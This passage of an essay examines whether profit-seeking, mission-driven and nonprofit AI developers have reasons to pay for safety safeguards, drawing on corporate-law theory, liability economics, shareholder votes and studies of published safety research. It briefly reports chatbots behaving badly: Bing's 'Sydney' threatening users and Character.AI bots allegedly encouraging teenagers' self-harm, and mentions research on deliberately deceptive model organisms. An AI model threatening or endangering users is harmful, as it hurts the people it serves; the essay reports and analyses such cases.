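A deeper objection to the third premise is that it includes the money a safeguard costs shareholders but leaves out the risk to everyone else if the safeguard is missing. Friedman himself says that the market rests on voluntary cooperation, in which nobody can coerce anybody, but bystanders have not agreed to bear this risk. Shareholders also cannot give a manager permission they do not have themselves. If it would be wrong for an owner to expose the neighbours to a lethal risk to save money, it is still wrong when the owner hires someone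 else to do it.

### Freeman's stakeholders, and a sceptical reply

The philosopher R. Edward Freeman rejected the idea that managers serve only the owners. In 1984 he defined a stakeholder as any group or individual who can affect a company's pursuit of its objectives or is affected by it. He and William Evan later gave stakeholder theory a moral basis taken from Kant.

1. Every person has a right not to be treated merely as a means to somebody else's ends.
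2. Managers who consider workers, customers or neighbours only for their effect on profit treat them merely as means.
3. Owning shares does not entitle anyone to have other people treated in this way.
4. Managers must therefore treat all these people's interests as ends, and give them a say in the company's decisions.

The right in the first premise is too weak to support the conclusion. A driver must take care not to hit pedestrians, but need not consult them about the route. A company could likewise respect strangers' rights by not endangering them, even if it is not run for their benefit.

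Under the broad definition of a stakeholder, almost everyone alive has a stake in a powerful AI model, and a duty to consider everyone gives a board little guidance. Evan and Freeman also used a narrower definition, which covers only groups vital to the company's survival and success. This would leave out most of the people who bear diffuse risk.

In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) describe themselves as friends of stakeholders. They want laws, regulations and carbon taxes to protect outsiders, and think relying on managers instead would make outsiders worse off.

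1. When interests conflict, stakeholder governance lets a company's leaders decide who counts and for how much.
2. Those leaders have strong incentives not to protect outsiders any further than shareholders' returns justify.
3. Wider discretion makes leaders less accountable to shareholders without making them accountable to anybody else.
4. Promises to outsiders weaken the demand for laws that would really protect them.
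5. Outsiders should therefore reject stakeholder governance and press for such laws.

Bebchuk and Tallarita rely mainly on a 2019 statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, that committed its signatories to "deliver value" to workers, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. When they surveyed the companies that joined, they found that most of the chief executives had not asked their boards about it before or after signing. This suggests that the executives did not expect the statement to change how their companies treated people. Most of the companies' governance guidelines also continued to put shareholders first.

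In *Professor Bebchuk's Errant Attack on Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Wachtell Lipton, a law firm that advises corporate boards, answered an early version of Bebchuk and Tallarita's argument and insisted on the "pressing need to abandon shareholder primacy". Bebchuk and Tallarita suspect that some support for stakeholder governance comes from a wish to give managers more discretion. Dodd had noticed much the same thing in 1932.

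The second premise, about incentives, fits ordinary listed companies best. Directors who own no shares and are chosen by a trust have less to gain from a high share price. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, questions whether this is enough, since employees and large suppliers with a stake in future profits can press a board as hard as shareholders do. The fourth premise is harder to test. A company can make promises and support regulation at the same time, and a published promise may even give legislators a starting text.

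### Heath on market failures

In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), the Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath begins with the reason for letting companies seek profit at all.

1. Society lets companies pursue profit because, in a competitive market, this leads to an efficient use of resources, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing.
2. Markets do this only under certain conditions: prices cover all the costs of a product, buyers know what they are buying, and no seller dominates.
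3. Profit that a company makes by exploiting the absence of those conditions lacks the justification in the first premise.
4. Companies may therefore seek profit, but not by exploiting market failures, even where the law allows it.

Heath thus condemns much lawful behaviour without condemning the profit motive. In his view, it is wrong to pass costs on to third parties or to oppose a regulation that would correct a market failure. The second claim answers the question about lobbying that Friedman left open. Mejia and Mass point out that Heath's 2023 book, *Ethics for Capitalists*, extends the approach from managers to everyone in the economy. By that standard, an investor who urges a company to skip a safeguard would also be at fault. The philosopher Jason Brennan, reviewing the earlier book, called the approach "perhaps the only good general theory of business ethics".

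Endörfer and Larue, in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, object that even a perfectly competitive market can permit serious harm, because a market can be efficient while some people do very badly. This matters less for diffuse risk, since a danger that a company imposes on strangers without paying for it is already a market failure. Their more damaging objection here is that, in real markets, Heath's rule is too demanding if it aims at full efficiency and too weak if it gives up that aim. If only one developer paid for every risk it created, it might lose its customers to one that paid for none, and the public would be no safer. Moriarty also thinks that the theory, as it stands, fails to guide real businesspeople, though he suggests two ways to adapt it.

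### What shareholders want

Friedman assumed that owners mostly want money. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, keep the premise that managers serve the owners but drop that assumption.

1. A company should serve its shareholders.
2. Shareholders are ordinary people, and many of them will give up some money to avoid harming others.
3. A company can often prevent a harm more cheaply than its shareholders could undo it with their dividends.
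4. Serving shareholders can therefore mean giving up profit, and the company should let them vote on when to do so.

Hart and Zingales give the example of Walmart selling high-capacity ammunition magazines, of the kind used in mass shootings. Shareholders who worry about shootings could donate the profits to a gun-control campaign, but stopping the sales would probably be more effective. Hart and Zingales accept that Friedman was right about plain charitable gifts, which shareholders can make just as well themselves.

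They give each shareholder a number, λ, for the weight that the person puts on other people's welfare, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as their own). In the 2017 model, a shareholder votes for the safer course if

λ > profit given up ÷ harm prevented.

In *The New Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales (2022) apply a different formula to the retailer Costco. Suppose that raising chickens without antibiotics would cost the company 120 and reduce the harm from drug-resistant infections by 180. If there are three equal shareholders, each votes for the change when λ is above 0.4. With 100 equal shareholders, the threshold falls to about 0.02, because each loses only 1.2 while the public still gains 180. Under the 2017 formula, the threshold is 120/180, or about 0.67, however many shareholders there are.

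The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about how responsible shareholders feel. In the 2017 model, someone who owns 1% of the shares feels responsible for 1% of the harm, so only very altruistic small shareholders will vote for safety. In the 2022 model, the same person feels responsible for all of the harm, so almost any decent group of small shareholders will vote for safety. Nobody can say which prediction is right without finding out how responsible real shareholders feel.

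Whatever the formula, the people at risk have no vote. Their protection depends entirely on the shareholders' consciences, which at SpaceX or DeepSeek means mostly one person's. This is a serious objection to treating the first premise as a company's whole duty.

### A lawful product that could kill strangers

Suppose a company can lawfully sell a product that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident that kills 100,000 people, none of them customers. The expected number of deaths is ten. A $60 million safeguard would remove the danger, but the company would not recover the cost. If each life is valued at $10 million, which is close to the figures American regulators use, the safeguard prevents $100 million of expected harm.

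| Position | Should the company add the safeguard? |
|---|---|
| Dodd | Its managers may |
| Berle | Not at shareholders' expense, until the law creates an enforceable duty to the public |
| Friedman | No, unless ethical custom already forbids putting bystanders at such risk |
| Freeman | Probably, though the theory has no exchange rate between $60 million and ten lives |
| Bebchuk and Tallarita | The public should not count on it, and should get a law that requires it |
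| Heath | Yes, because otherwise it profits from a cost that other people bear |
| Hart and Zingales | If shareholders vote for it, which takes a λ above 0.6 on the 2017 formula and far less on the 2022 one |

All seven positions are compatible with a law that requires the safeguard, and several depend on such a law. None permits the company to lie about the danger, since even Friedman's narrowest rules exclude deception. Friedman would also not object if all the owners had agreed beforehand to put safety first. The dispute is therefore about an ordinary company that knows of a danger, would lose money by preventing it and has no legal duty to do so. New kinds of AI risk are likely to arise in this way, because the developer often learns of them first.

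Hart and Zingales describe a harder case, in which a company's competitor has already chosen a dirtier and cheaper technology. If the company chooses the clean one, it may lose the whole market, and the damage will happen anyway. They leave open whether it is acceptable to do a bad thing that others would do in your absence. The excuse that others would do it anyway holds only if the rival is really ready to replace the company's sales and the company's own version is no more dangerous than the rival's. A company that speeds up the whole industry by competing cannot use this excuse.

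### Who decides what benefits humanity?

OpenAI states in its charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The person a fiduciary serves can usually give instructions, sue over a breach, or at least point to a document that defines the job. Humanity did not appoint OpenAI's directors and cannot dismiss them. Latsonas finds it hard to see how such a broad duty could bind anyone. As early as 2017, Sam Altman said that OpenAI wanted to be accountable only to "humanity as a whole". In practice, this comes close to having managers who answer to no one, as Berle feared.

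Friedman had made the same complaint about executives with a social conscience. Such an executive is "legislator, executive and jurist" at once, without having been elected. The objection is stronger against a board that chooses its own successors, as nonprofit boards commonly do. Hart and Zingales think that self-renewing boards work well in charitable foundations, whose main task is deciding where money should go. In a business, though, they can keep incompetent managers in place. The OpenAI Foundation has to both give money away and oversee a business.

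A profit-seeking board has no mandate from the public either. When it releases a risky product, it imposes the risk on strangers without asking them. The legitimacy objection is therefore a poor reason to prefer shareholder primacy, but a better reason to distinguish between the kinds of decision a mission might cover. Friedman asked how a business executive could know which actions would reduce inflation. An AI developer does know a lot about the dangers of its own models, but that knowledge doesn't qualify it to decide how the world should share the wealth from AI or how much power AI systems should have.

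A board needs much less authority to hold back a dangerous model than to decide what is good for humanity. Holding a model back can still lead to deaths if it would have helped cure a disease. But a board that delays a release and tells the government why leaves the decision about what is good for humanity to officials whom voters can remove.

### Duty and prediction

A company that ought to weigh a risk may still ignore it. Dodd admitted that managers might be too close to profit-seeking capital, or too exposed to less scrupulous competitors, to act on the responsibilities he wanted them to be allowed to take on. Berle thought trusting them to do so amounted to "a pious wish that something nice will come out of it all". Hart and Zingales expect market pressure to push even well-meaning companies towards profit, a tendency they call amoral drift.

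If Heath is right, the company that leaves out the $60 million safeguard does something wrong. But it also keeps the $60 million, and in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 there is no accident. Predicting its choice requires knowing what the people in charge would gain by leaving the safeguard out, and how much of the loss they would bear if the accident happened.

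## Why a profit-seeking company discounts harm to strangers

A company that leaves out a safeguard keeps all the money the safeguard would have cost, but usually bears only part of the loss if an accident follows. Other people bear the rest, which economists call an externality. The company's share depends mainly on how likely a court is to hold it liable and on the value of its assets, which limits what it can pay.

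### Society's sum and the company's sum

Precautions cost money, so society does not want an unlimited amount of them. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, defines the efficient level of care as the one that makes this total as small as possible:

x + p(x) × L

The cost of care is x, the probability of an accident at that level of care is p(x), and the harm an accident would do is L. Each extra dollar spent on care makes an accident less likely, but by less than the dollar before. Society should keep spending on care until the last dollar reduces the expected harm by one dollar.

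A company interested only in profit minimises a different total:

x + p(x) × q × min(L, A)

In this formula, q is the chance that a court holds the company liable after an accident, A is the value of everything the company could lose, and min(L, A) is the smaller of L and A. The company stops spending more on care when another dollar would save it less than a dollar of its own expected payments. It therefore spends too little if q is below 100% or if the harm is greater than A.

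Shavell's model includes A, the cap on what an injurer can pay, but not q, the chance that the injurer is held liable. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that economists had used the same terms for people who escape the courts and people who cannot pay, and propose separating the two. The problems need different remedies because better accident investigation raises q but does not change A.

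The cap exists because of limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose what they invested in a company but not their other property. The rule lets people invest in companies they do not run, but it also means that the victims of a very large accident can collect only what the company owns. Lawyers call someone who cannot pay the full damages "judgment proof". Shavell's judgment-proof problem is that such a person has less reason to take care, because someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000.

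Shavell also gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on running it safely. An AI developer must likewise decide whether to build a dangerous model and how carefully to guard it.

### A $2 billion safeguard

In a hypothetical example, an AI company worth $1.5 trillion has a new model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. A $2 billion safeguard would halve that chance, reducing the expected harm to society by $50 billion (0.5% of $10 trillion), which is 25 times the safeguard's cost.

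The company estimates a 20% chance that a court would hold it liable, and it cannot lose more than $1.5 trillion. The safeguard is therefore worth 0.5% × 20% × $1.5 trillion, or $1.5 billion, to the company's owners. Buying it would leave them $500 million worse off, so a company that wants only profit would not buy it.

This company counts three cents of every dollar of harm. If it were certain to be held liable, it would count 15 cents, and it would buy the safeguard because the safeguard would be worth $7.5 billion to it. But it would still refuse a safeguard that cost $10 billion, even though society would gain five times that amount.

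The cap also leaves a profit-seeking company with some reason to prevent catastrophes but very little reason to make them less severe, because any loss beyond $1.5 trillion makes no difference to the owners. For example, a safeguard that left the chance of an accident at 1% but reduced the damage from $10 trillion to $2 trillion would save the public an expected $80 billion and save the company nothing.

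Whatever the exact figures, a company that expects to pay for only part of the harm it causes gains less from taking care than society does. A model like this can therefore show that an incentive to discount harm exists, but the size of that incentive in a given company is much harder to establish. In the example, the company would buy the safeguard if the chance of liability were 27% instead of 20%, and courts have dealt with too few AI accidents for anyone to know which figure is closer to the truth. Economists have measured how polluters respond to limits on their liability, but those findings are only a rough guide to how AI companies behave.

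The formula also does not measure how much a particular board cares about profit. Anthropic's and OpenAI's investors have limited liability too, so both companies have the same financial incentive as Meta. A mission changes the outcome only if it makes directors take into account harm that their company will never pay for.

### When profit and safety agree

The same calculation gives different answers for different dangers. The company in this table is worth $1.5 trillion, except in the last row.

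| Danger and safeguard | Chance of being held liable | Cost of safeguard | Worth to society | Worth to company | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leak of customers' data does $200 million of harm; chance cut from 10% to 5% | 90% | $5 million | $10 million | $9 million | Yes |
| Fraudsters use the model to cheat strangers of $1 billion; chance cut from 50% to 25% | 5% | $50 million | $250 million | $12.5 million | No |
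| The $10 trillion catastrophe; chance cut from 1% to 0.5% | 20% | $2 billion | $50 billion | $1.5 billion | No |
| The same catastrophe, with certain liability | 100% | $2 billion | $50 billion | $7.5 billion | Yes |
| The same again, for a company worth $100 billion | 100% | $2 billion | $50 billion | $0.5 billion | No |

Preventing the data leak serves both profit and safety because the harm is small, easy to trace and falls on customers, who know whom to sue. The fraud is also small, but the company has less financial reason to prevent it because the victims may never learn whose model wrote the messages that fooled them. In the last row, even certain liability doesn't give a smaller company enough reason to prevent the harm, because it has so little to lose by comparison. This suggests that young developers with powerful models deserve particular attention.

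### Reputation and customers' trust

Companies also fear losing customers and staff. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, expect a good reputation for safety to help an AI developer attract both. They cite the launch of Bing Chat, which hurt Microsoft's reputation when the chatbot's alter ego, "Sydney", threatened users. Concern for reputation can even make a company more careful than society needs, because an offensive reply that does little harm can still make headlines.

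This is a good reply to the $2 billion example. If the catastrophe would ruin the company whatever the courts decided, its owners would lose the full $1.5 trillion, and the safeguard would be worth $7.5 billion to them. But they can't lose more than the whole company, so they would still refuse the $10 billion safeguard.

Reputation also depends on what outsiders can find out. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, observe that only developers have the user logs and incident reports that show how their models fail in use. The people best placed to discover a problem therefore have financial reasons to play it down. Delaney and colleagues see a similar weakness in safety tests, since a company that wants to show its model passed has a reason to design easy tests.

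Lawsuits against one company do not always deter its competitors either. Strauss and colleagues describe lawsuits alleging that Character.AI's chatbots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves after the teenagers had romantic relationships with the bots. Meta later allowed its own bots to engage in a wider range of explicit romantic role-play.

### Insurance

In principle, insurance removes the cap, because the insurer can pay what the company cannot. But a company near the cap has little reason to buy insurance. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends seven-tenths of the premium covering losses that the victims would otherwise have borne.

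The AI company has a stronger version of the same motive. Full cover at a fair price would cost it $20 billion (1% × 20% × $10 trillion). Without insurance, it expects to pay only $3 billion, so if it bought full cover, it would be spending $17 billion for other people's benefit.

A government could make the insurance compulsory. If the insurer could check for the safeguard, it would lower the premium from $20 billion to $10 billion for a company that had it, so the company would spend $2 billion on the safeguard. Because the premium would reflect the harm the model might do, the company would also have to consider whether the model was worth releasing at all.

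Compulsory liability insurance makes a company more careful only if insurers can observe how careful it is. Shavell imagines a utility with $200 million in assets that must carry a $1 billion policy. If the insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its operators, the utility may train them worse than it would have without insurance, because its own $200 million is no longer at risk. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) again finds that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and weaken care when they can't.

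An AI insurer would have to distinguish safeguards that work from those that have only passed the developer's tests. No insurer could pay a $10 trillion claim, so insurance is most promising for accidents whose damages exceed a small developer's assets but not an insurer's.

### Strict liability and regulation

Some people would make AI developers strictly liable, so that a company would have to pay for harm its model caused, however careful it had been. Under negligence, the usual alternative, a company pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness, which may be very difficult if the evidence is inside the company.

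The $2 billion example assumes strict liability, and the 20% reflects how hard it is to prove that the model caused the harm. Under a negligence rule with the same 20%, the company would buy the safeguard. It would expect to pay $3 billion without the safeguard but would owe nothing with it, because it would have taken proper care. Spending $2 billion would therefore save it $3 billion. Shavell proves the general version of this result.

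The advantage of a negligence rule is easily lost. If having to prove carelessness lowered the chance of liability from 20% to 10%, the company would expect to pay only $1.5 billion without the safeguard and would decline it again. The court must also know that proper care requires this safeguard, which may be unclear for a new technology. And a careful company would pay nothing for harm from the remaining 0.5% risk, so it would have too little reason to ask whether to release the model.

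Even the ranking of strict liability and negligence depends on a technical assumption. Shavell assumed that taking care does not reduce the money available to victims, and regarded this assumption as unimportant. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* shows that if care costs money, strict liability produces more care than negligence. Economists therefore agree much more about the incentive to take too little care than about which liability rule would best correct it.

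No liability rule can make a company pay more than it has. The law can also make others liable, such as a parent company, and Shavell expects this to reduce risk when those others have money at stake and some control. The threat of prison can influence executives who have nothing left to lose financially, but enforcing it is costly.

A regulator can avoid the cap by requiring the safeguard. If every developer must have it, none has to fear losing the race to a less careful competitor. But the regulator must know what to require, and AI developers often know more about their models than officials do. A company that obeys the rule also doesn't pay for the risk that remains, which in the example is $50 billion of expected harm to the public.

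Another option is to let only companies with enough assets do dangerous work. Shavell objects that this rule is crude, because it could exclude someone who can pay for a chemical plant's expected losses, say $100,000, but not the $2 million that a bad accident would cost. In AI, such a rule would favour the largest companies, and even they could not cover a $10 trillion loss.

Shavell concludes that a combination of policies would probably work best, since each has faults. A company's motive should matter less where regulators already require a safeguard and can check it, and more for dangers that so far only the developer knows about.

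### Long-term and diversified owners

Owners who plan to keep a company for years should be more willing than owners who plan to sell next year to buy safeguards that last. Suppose the 1% risk recurs every year and the $2 billion safeguard lasts for ten years. An owner who looks only one year ahead expects to save $1.5 billion, which is less than the safeguard costs, and declines. An owner who looks ten years ahead expects to save about $15 billion, before discounting for the wait, and buys. If the company had to pay $2 billion again every year, neither owner would buy, because each year's cost would exceed that year's saving.

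An investor with shares in the whole economy has a further reason to care about this harm, as James McRitchie argued in the suit against Meta's directors. Suppose $3 trillion of the $10 trillion harm would fall on other listed companies. The safeguard would save those companies an expected $15 billion, 30 times the $500 million it would cost the AI company's owners, so this investor would want the AI company to buy it.

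In *When Fiduciaries Collide*, Rissman imagines a conflict between the trustee of a diversified retirement fund and the directors of a company that pollutes and pays very low wages. Because McRitchie lost in court, Delaware directors need not serve the fund's other investments, but the trustee can still vote and try to persuade the board.

We should expect less of diversified investors than the arithmetic suggests, for two reasons. Harm to strangers affects them financially only when it lowers the value of their holdings, and much human suffering has no effect on share prices. They are also less diversified than they used to be. The ten largest American stocks now make up more than a third of the market, up from 18% a decade ago, according to InvestorDaily's *AI concentration risk growing faster than investors realise*. Large technology companies dominate that group, so an ordinary index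 fund gains a great deal when AI spending pays off.

### How shareholders have voted

Votes at annual meetings give some evidence of what these investors want. In the United States, shareholders can propose resolutions, which usually ask the board for a report and do not bind it. Average support for AI-related proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Across the market, proposals on all subjects averaged 27.9% support in 2026, according to Randall's *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (2026).

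Founders' shares explain part of the gap. The founders control 60.8% of the votes at Meta and 52.9% at Alphabet, so a proposal they oppose cannot pass. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, estimates what the result would have been without the shares that carry ten votes each. It assumes that the holders of those shares all voted as the board recommended. Microsoft has no such class of shares, so its published results from December 2025 need no adjustment.

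| Proposal | Votes in favour | Estimate without ten-vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: one vote for every share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Alphabet: oversight of the data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet: risks from AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet: data privacy governance | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| Alphabet: AI oversight by the board's audit committee | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet: water use and AI | 1.5% | 4.6% |
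| Microsoft: data operations in human rights hotspots | 27.5% | – |
| Microsoft: checks on customers' misuse of AI and cloud services | 26.3% | – |
| Microsoft: oversight of AI data use | 13.4% | – |
| Microsoft: AI tools for oil and gas production | 8.8% | – |

Nearly all of Alphabet's outside shareholders wanted more votes for themselves, so they were willing to oppose the board. Most still voted against every AI proposal, though more than a third supported the one on training data, compared with 12.2% in the official result.

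Some large diversified investors did act as the theory predicts. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the world's largest, backed a proposal that Alphabet report on how governments might use its cloud and AI services for surveillance and censorship, as Nolan (2026) reports in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*. This was apparently the data privacy proposal in the table. Microsoft shareholders are due to vote again on the proposal about customers' misuse on December 8, 2026. Its filers now hold more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, up from $80 million a year earlier, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026).

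A vote against a report can also mean that an investor trusts the board or dislikes the particular request. SHARE, which proposed the role for Alphabet's audit committee, argued that Meta and Microsoft had already given a board committee responsibility for AI. Alphabet answered that it had created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless the proposer has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution.

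None of the proposals in the table was about an AI catastrophe. Most were about more familiar harms, which their sponsors often presented as risks to the company. The training-data proposal, for instance, covered risks to "operations and finances, and to public welfare". The votes are therefore only indirect evidence of how shareholders would weigh a $10 trillion danger to strangers.

The activist investor SOC Investment Group acknowledges in *Artificial Intelligence* that the pace of AI development poses significant, "and perhaps existential", risks to society. Yet it has filed proposals at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle asking whether their AI spending will earn an adequate return. In its proposal to Amazon, SOC Investment Group (2026) notes that the company's shares fell 7% after it spent nearly $19 billion more than analysts had expected. The group may well care about both problems,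 but lost returns are easier to raise with other shareholders.

Shareholder proposals may soon become a weaker way to press a company. For the 2026 season, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, largely stopped reviewing companies' reasons for leaving proposals off the ballot. Submissions fell from 951 to about 789, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). Amazon tried to exclude seven proposals that year, and none reached a vote. The SEC has since moved to end federal oversight of such proposals, though Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' right to make them through 2027 (Holloway 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*).

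### Which safety research pays

Companies also reveal their priorities in the research they publish. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 papers on safe AI development, published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, by kind of research. For each kind, they asked whether it would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

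The largest group of papers (39%) was about training models on people's judgments of their answers. This began as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot much more helpful, so a company would pay for it even if it didn't care about safety. Another 24% were about the inner workings of models, 13% about making models reliable in unusual situations, and 11% about testing for dangerous abilities. Each of these has some commercial use. For example, a more reliable model can do more valuable work.

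Delaney and colleagues found three areas with few or no papers and little commercial reason for companies to publish more:

- Model organisms of misalignment are simple AI systems that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise dangerous in order to study them. There was one paper. Such work can alarm the public and encourage regulation, and a company that knows about a danger is easier to sue for negligence.
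- Multi-agent safety concerns harm that arises when several AI systems interact. There were no papers. If systems from three developers cause an accident together, it may be impossible to say who is to blame.
- Safety by design looks for ways of building AI that would be safer from the start than today's methods. There were two papers. Any benefit is probably years away, and the resulting systems might be less capable at first.

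The multi-agent case fits the company's formula closely, because a harm that nobody can trace has a low q. The concern about model organisms is more troubling, because it means liability for negligence can discourage a company from looking for dangers.

These findings are suggestive but are far from a test. Delaney and colleagues used their own judgment to assess the incentives, and companies keep some safety research secret. DeepMind had also done relevant multi-agent work that their search did not cover.

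Strauss and colleagues studied a larger sample of 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release. Only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise when people use the models, such as persuasion, misinformation, and errors in medical or financial settings. Strauss and colleagues attribute this partly to commercial incentives, because research on a product's failures can hurt sales or attract regulators.

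But the figure for the universities was only 6%, and they have no AI products to protect. Academics may publish so little on these problems because they lack access to data from deployed systems, but that cannot explain why the companies publish so little. Some of the problems, such as coding errors, mainly harm customers, so a profit-seeking company has good reason to work on them and may fix them without publishing a paper.

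Anthropic fits the commercial explanation less well than the other companies. Its researchers pioneered work on model organisms, for which Delaney and colleagues found almost no commercial reason. Anthropic also produced most of the papers on models' inner workings. Delaney and colleagues suggest that this work may owe more to the company's values and history than to ordinary business incentives, though they note that such research, when impressive, also helps a company hire technical staff.

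## How a mission can restrain an organisation, fail, or add to the risk

Besides leading an organisation to fund research that profit would not support, a mission might make it more careful. Economists suggest this could be because the people in charge gain less by cutting corners, or because the staff care more about the result.

### Why people trust nonprofits

Someone who gives $50 to feed refugees abroad will probably never find out whether the food arrived. A business that took the money could deliver less than it promised and pay the difference to its owners. In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann called this problem contract failure, because a contract gives little protection to people who can't check what they paid for. Nonprofits are barred from distributing profits to the people who control them, a rule known as the nondistribution constraint,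 so those people have less to gain by cheating. Hansmann thought this was why donors and customers trust nonprofits with services whose quality is hard to judge.

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, turned this idea into a model of "soft incentives". Suppose the person running an organisation could save it $100,000 by skipping an inspection, but would need at least $60,000 to make up for the guilt and the risk to their reputation. An owner would keep the whole $100,000 and so would skip the inspection. A nonprofit manager could enjoy the saving only indirectly, through a nicer office or a shorter working day, and might value those at $40,000. The manager would therefore carry out the inspection, despite being no more honest than the owner.

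Glaeser and Shleifer show that even a selfish founder may choose the nonprofit form, because people will give more to an organisation that has less reason to cheat them. This choice is therefore weak evidence of a founder's good character, though it may restrain the founder afterwards. They add that a founder who also cares about quality has even less incentive to cheat.

The same reasoning partly extends to diffuse risk, because a nonprofit manager who saves money by endangering strangers can't keep that money either. But strangers don't choose the organisation that endangers them, so it gains no customers or donors by earning their trust. In a reply to a critic, Hansmann emphasised that contract failure is much weaker in the services that nonprofits typically sell than in those that donors typically fund. OpenAI began with donations and now depends on sales and investors, so the theory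 fits it less well than it once did.

The nondistribution constraint binds only the OpenAI Foundation, not OpenAI's operating company or Anthropic, though Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company. The theory therefore supports trusting the Foundation and the trustees a little more than ordinary directors, but gives little reason to trust the companies they oversee.

*Rethinking the contract-failure theory*, a 2026 article in the American Business Law Journal, rejects even the basic argument. It points out that a nonprofit manager chooses between good work and bad work, not between running a nonprofit and owning a business, and that bad work takes less effort and costs less. It concludes that both kinds of organisation will cheat. In the inspection example, this would be right if avoiding guilt and protecting a reputation were worth only $30,000 to the manager, who would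 then skip the inspection for $40,000 of comfort, but wrong if they were worth $60,000. Theory can't settle how much managers mind cheating, so the dispute needs evidence from industries where nonprofits and businesses do the same work.

*Agents Without Principals*, an article on the economics of nonprofits, argues that without shareholders demanding profits, an organisation can become wasteful or spend money on activities its supporters would not have chosen. A nonprofit could use this freedom to fund safety work that has no commercial value, but it could also neglect safety for years without anyone in charge losing money.

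### Staff who share the aim

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), by Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak, explains why an organisation needs smaller bonuses if its workers share its mission. A nurse who cares about patients will check a dose without extra pay for each check. This matters for safety because a company can easily reward an engineer for launching on time but can't see the accidents that a careful engineer prevented.

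Besley and Ghatak also warned that people who join for one mission may resist changing it. That resistance could be useful in a company with a safety mission. If managers abandoned the mission, staff who had joined because of it would object, and AI researchers are scarce enough that managers would take a threat to leave seriously.

Staff can use the same threat against the mission, as OpenAI's did when almost all of them demanded Altman's return in 2023. Many may have thought this was best for the mission. They also held shares whose value depended on the company's survival, so outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

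### Amoral drift

Hart and Zingales explained how a company could lose its social aims even if most of its shareholders wanted to keep them, a process they called amoral drift. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 each while it pays for a safeguard. A bidder plans to buy the company and drop the safeguard, which would raise the value of each share to $120 but do $50 of public harm per share. The bidder offers shareholders $110 a share.

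A shareholder whose λ, the weight they give to other people's welfare, is 0.5 would refuse the bid if they alone could decide the company's future, because they count the harm as $25 a share and would gain only $10. But someone with one share in a million knows that their choice will almost certainly not affect whether the bid succeeds. Refusing would cost them $10 a share and protect nobody, so they sell. The other shareholders reason the same way, and the bidder gets a company that most shareholders would have voted to keep safe. Directors who expect such a bid may drop the safeguard themselves to keep their jobs.

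This mechanism operates only where outsiders can buy the company. Founders control enough votes at Meta, Alphabet, SpaceX and DeepSeek to block a takeover, so the mechanism poses little threat there. Hart and Zingales recommended such control as one defence against drift, along with boards that choose their own successors and charter clauses that protect the mission. Founder control works as a defence only if the founder wants to keep the mission.

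*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* traces the pressure on AI companies to "superstakeholders", its term for employees and suppliers who have a stake in future profits and are hard to replace. A salaried worker usually wants a stable employer, but an AI researcher with shares gains a fortune if a risky strategy succeeds and can quickly find another job if it fails. OpenAI's staff sold shares in February 2024 at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Microsoft invested in OpenAI and also provided its computing power, and Altman told an interviewer that losing Microsoft's servers would in effect paralyse the company.

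AI companies can't easily avoid creating superstakeholders. A young company has too little cash to match what scarce researchers could earn elsewhere, and banks are reluctant to lend to it, so it pays the researchers partly in shares. The Harvard chapter describes its account of events inside OpenAI as speculative. Its theory would have better support if staff with few shares had been less willing than their colleagues to threaten to leave.

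The chapter considers two ways to weaken the pressure. A company could give staff more shares if it met safety goals, but someone would have to set and measure those goals. Research on similar bonuses for environmental and social goals has found that executives nearly always reach their targets, which suggests that boards set easy ones. Such awards also typically pay out after three years, while some dangers may take decades to appear. Alternatively, a company could raise money through low-interest debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Existing shareholders would have a reason to defend the mission, because the new shares would leave them owning a smaller part of the company. But few investors are likely to lend as much as AI development needs on those terms.

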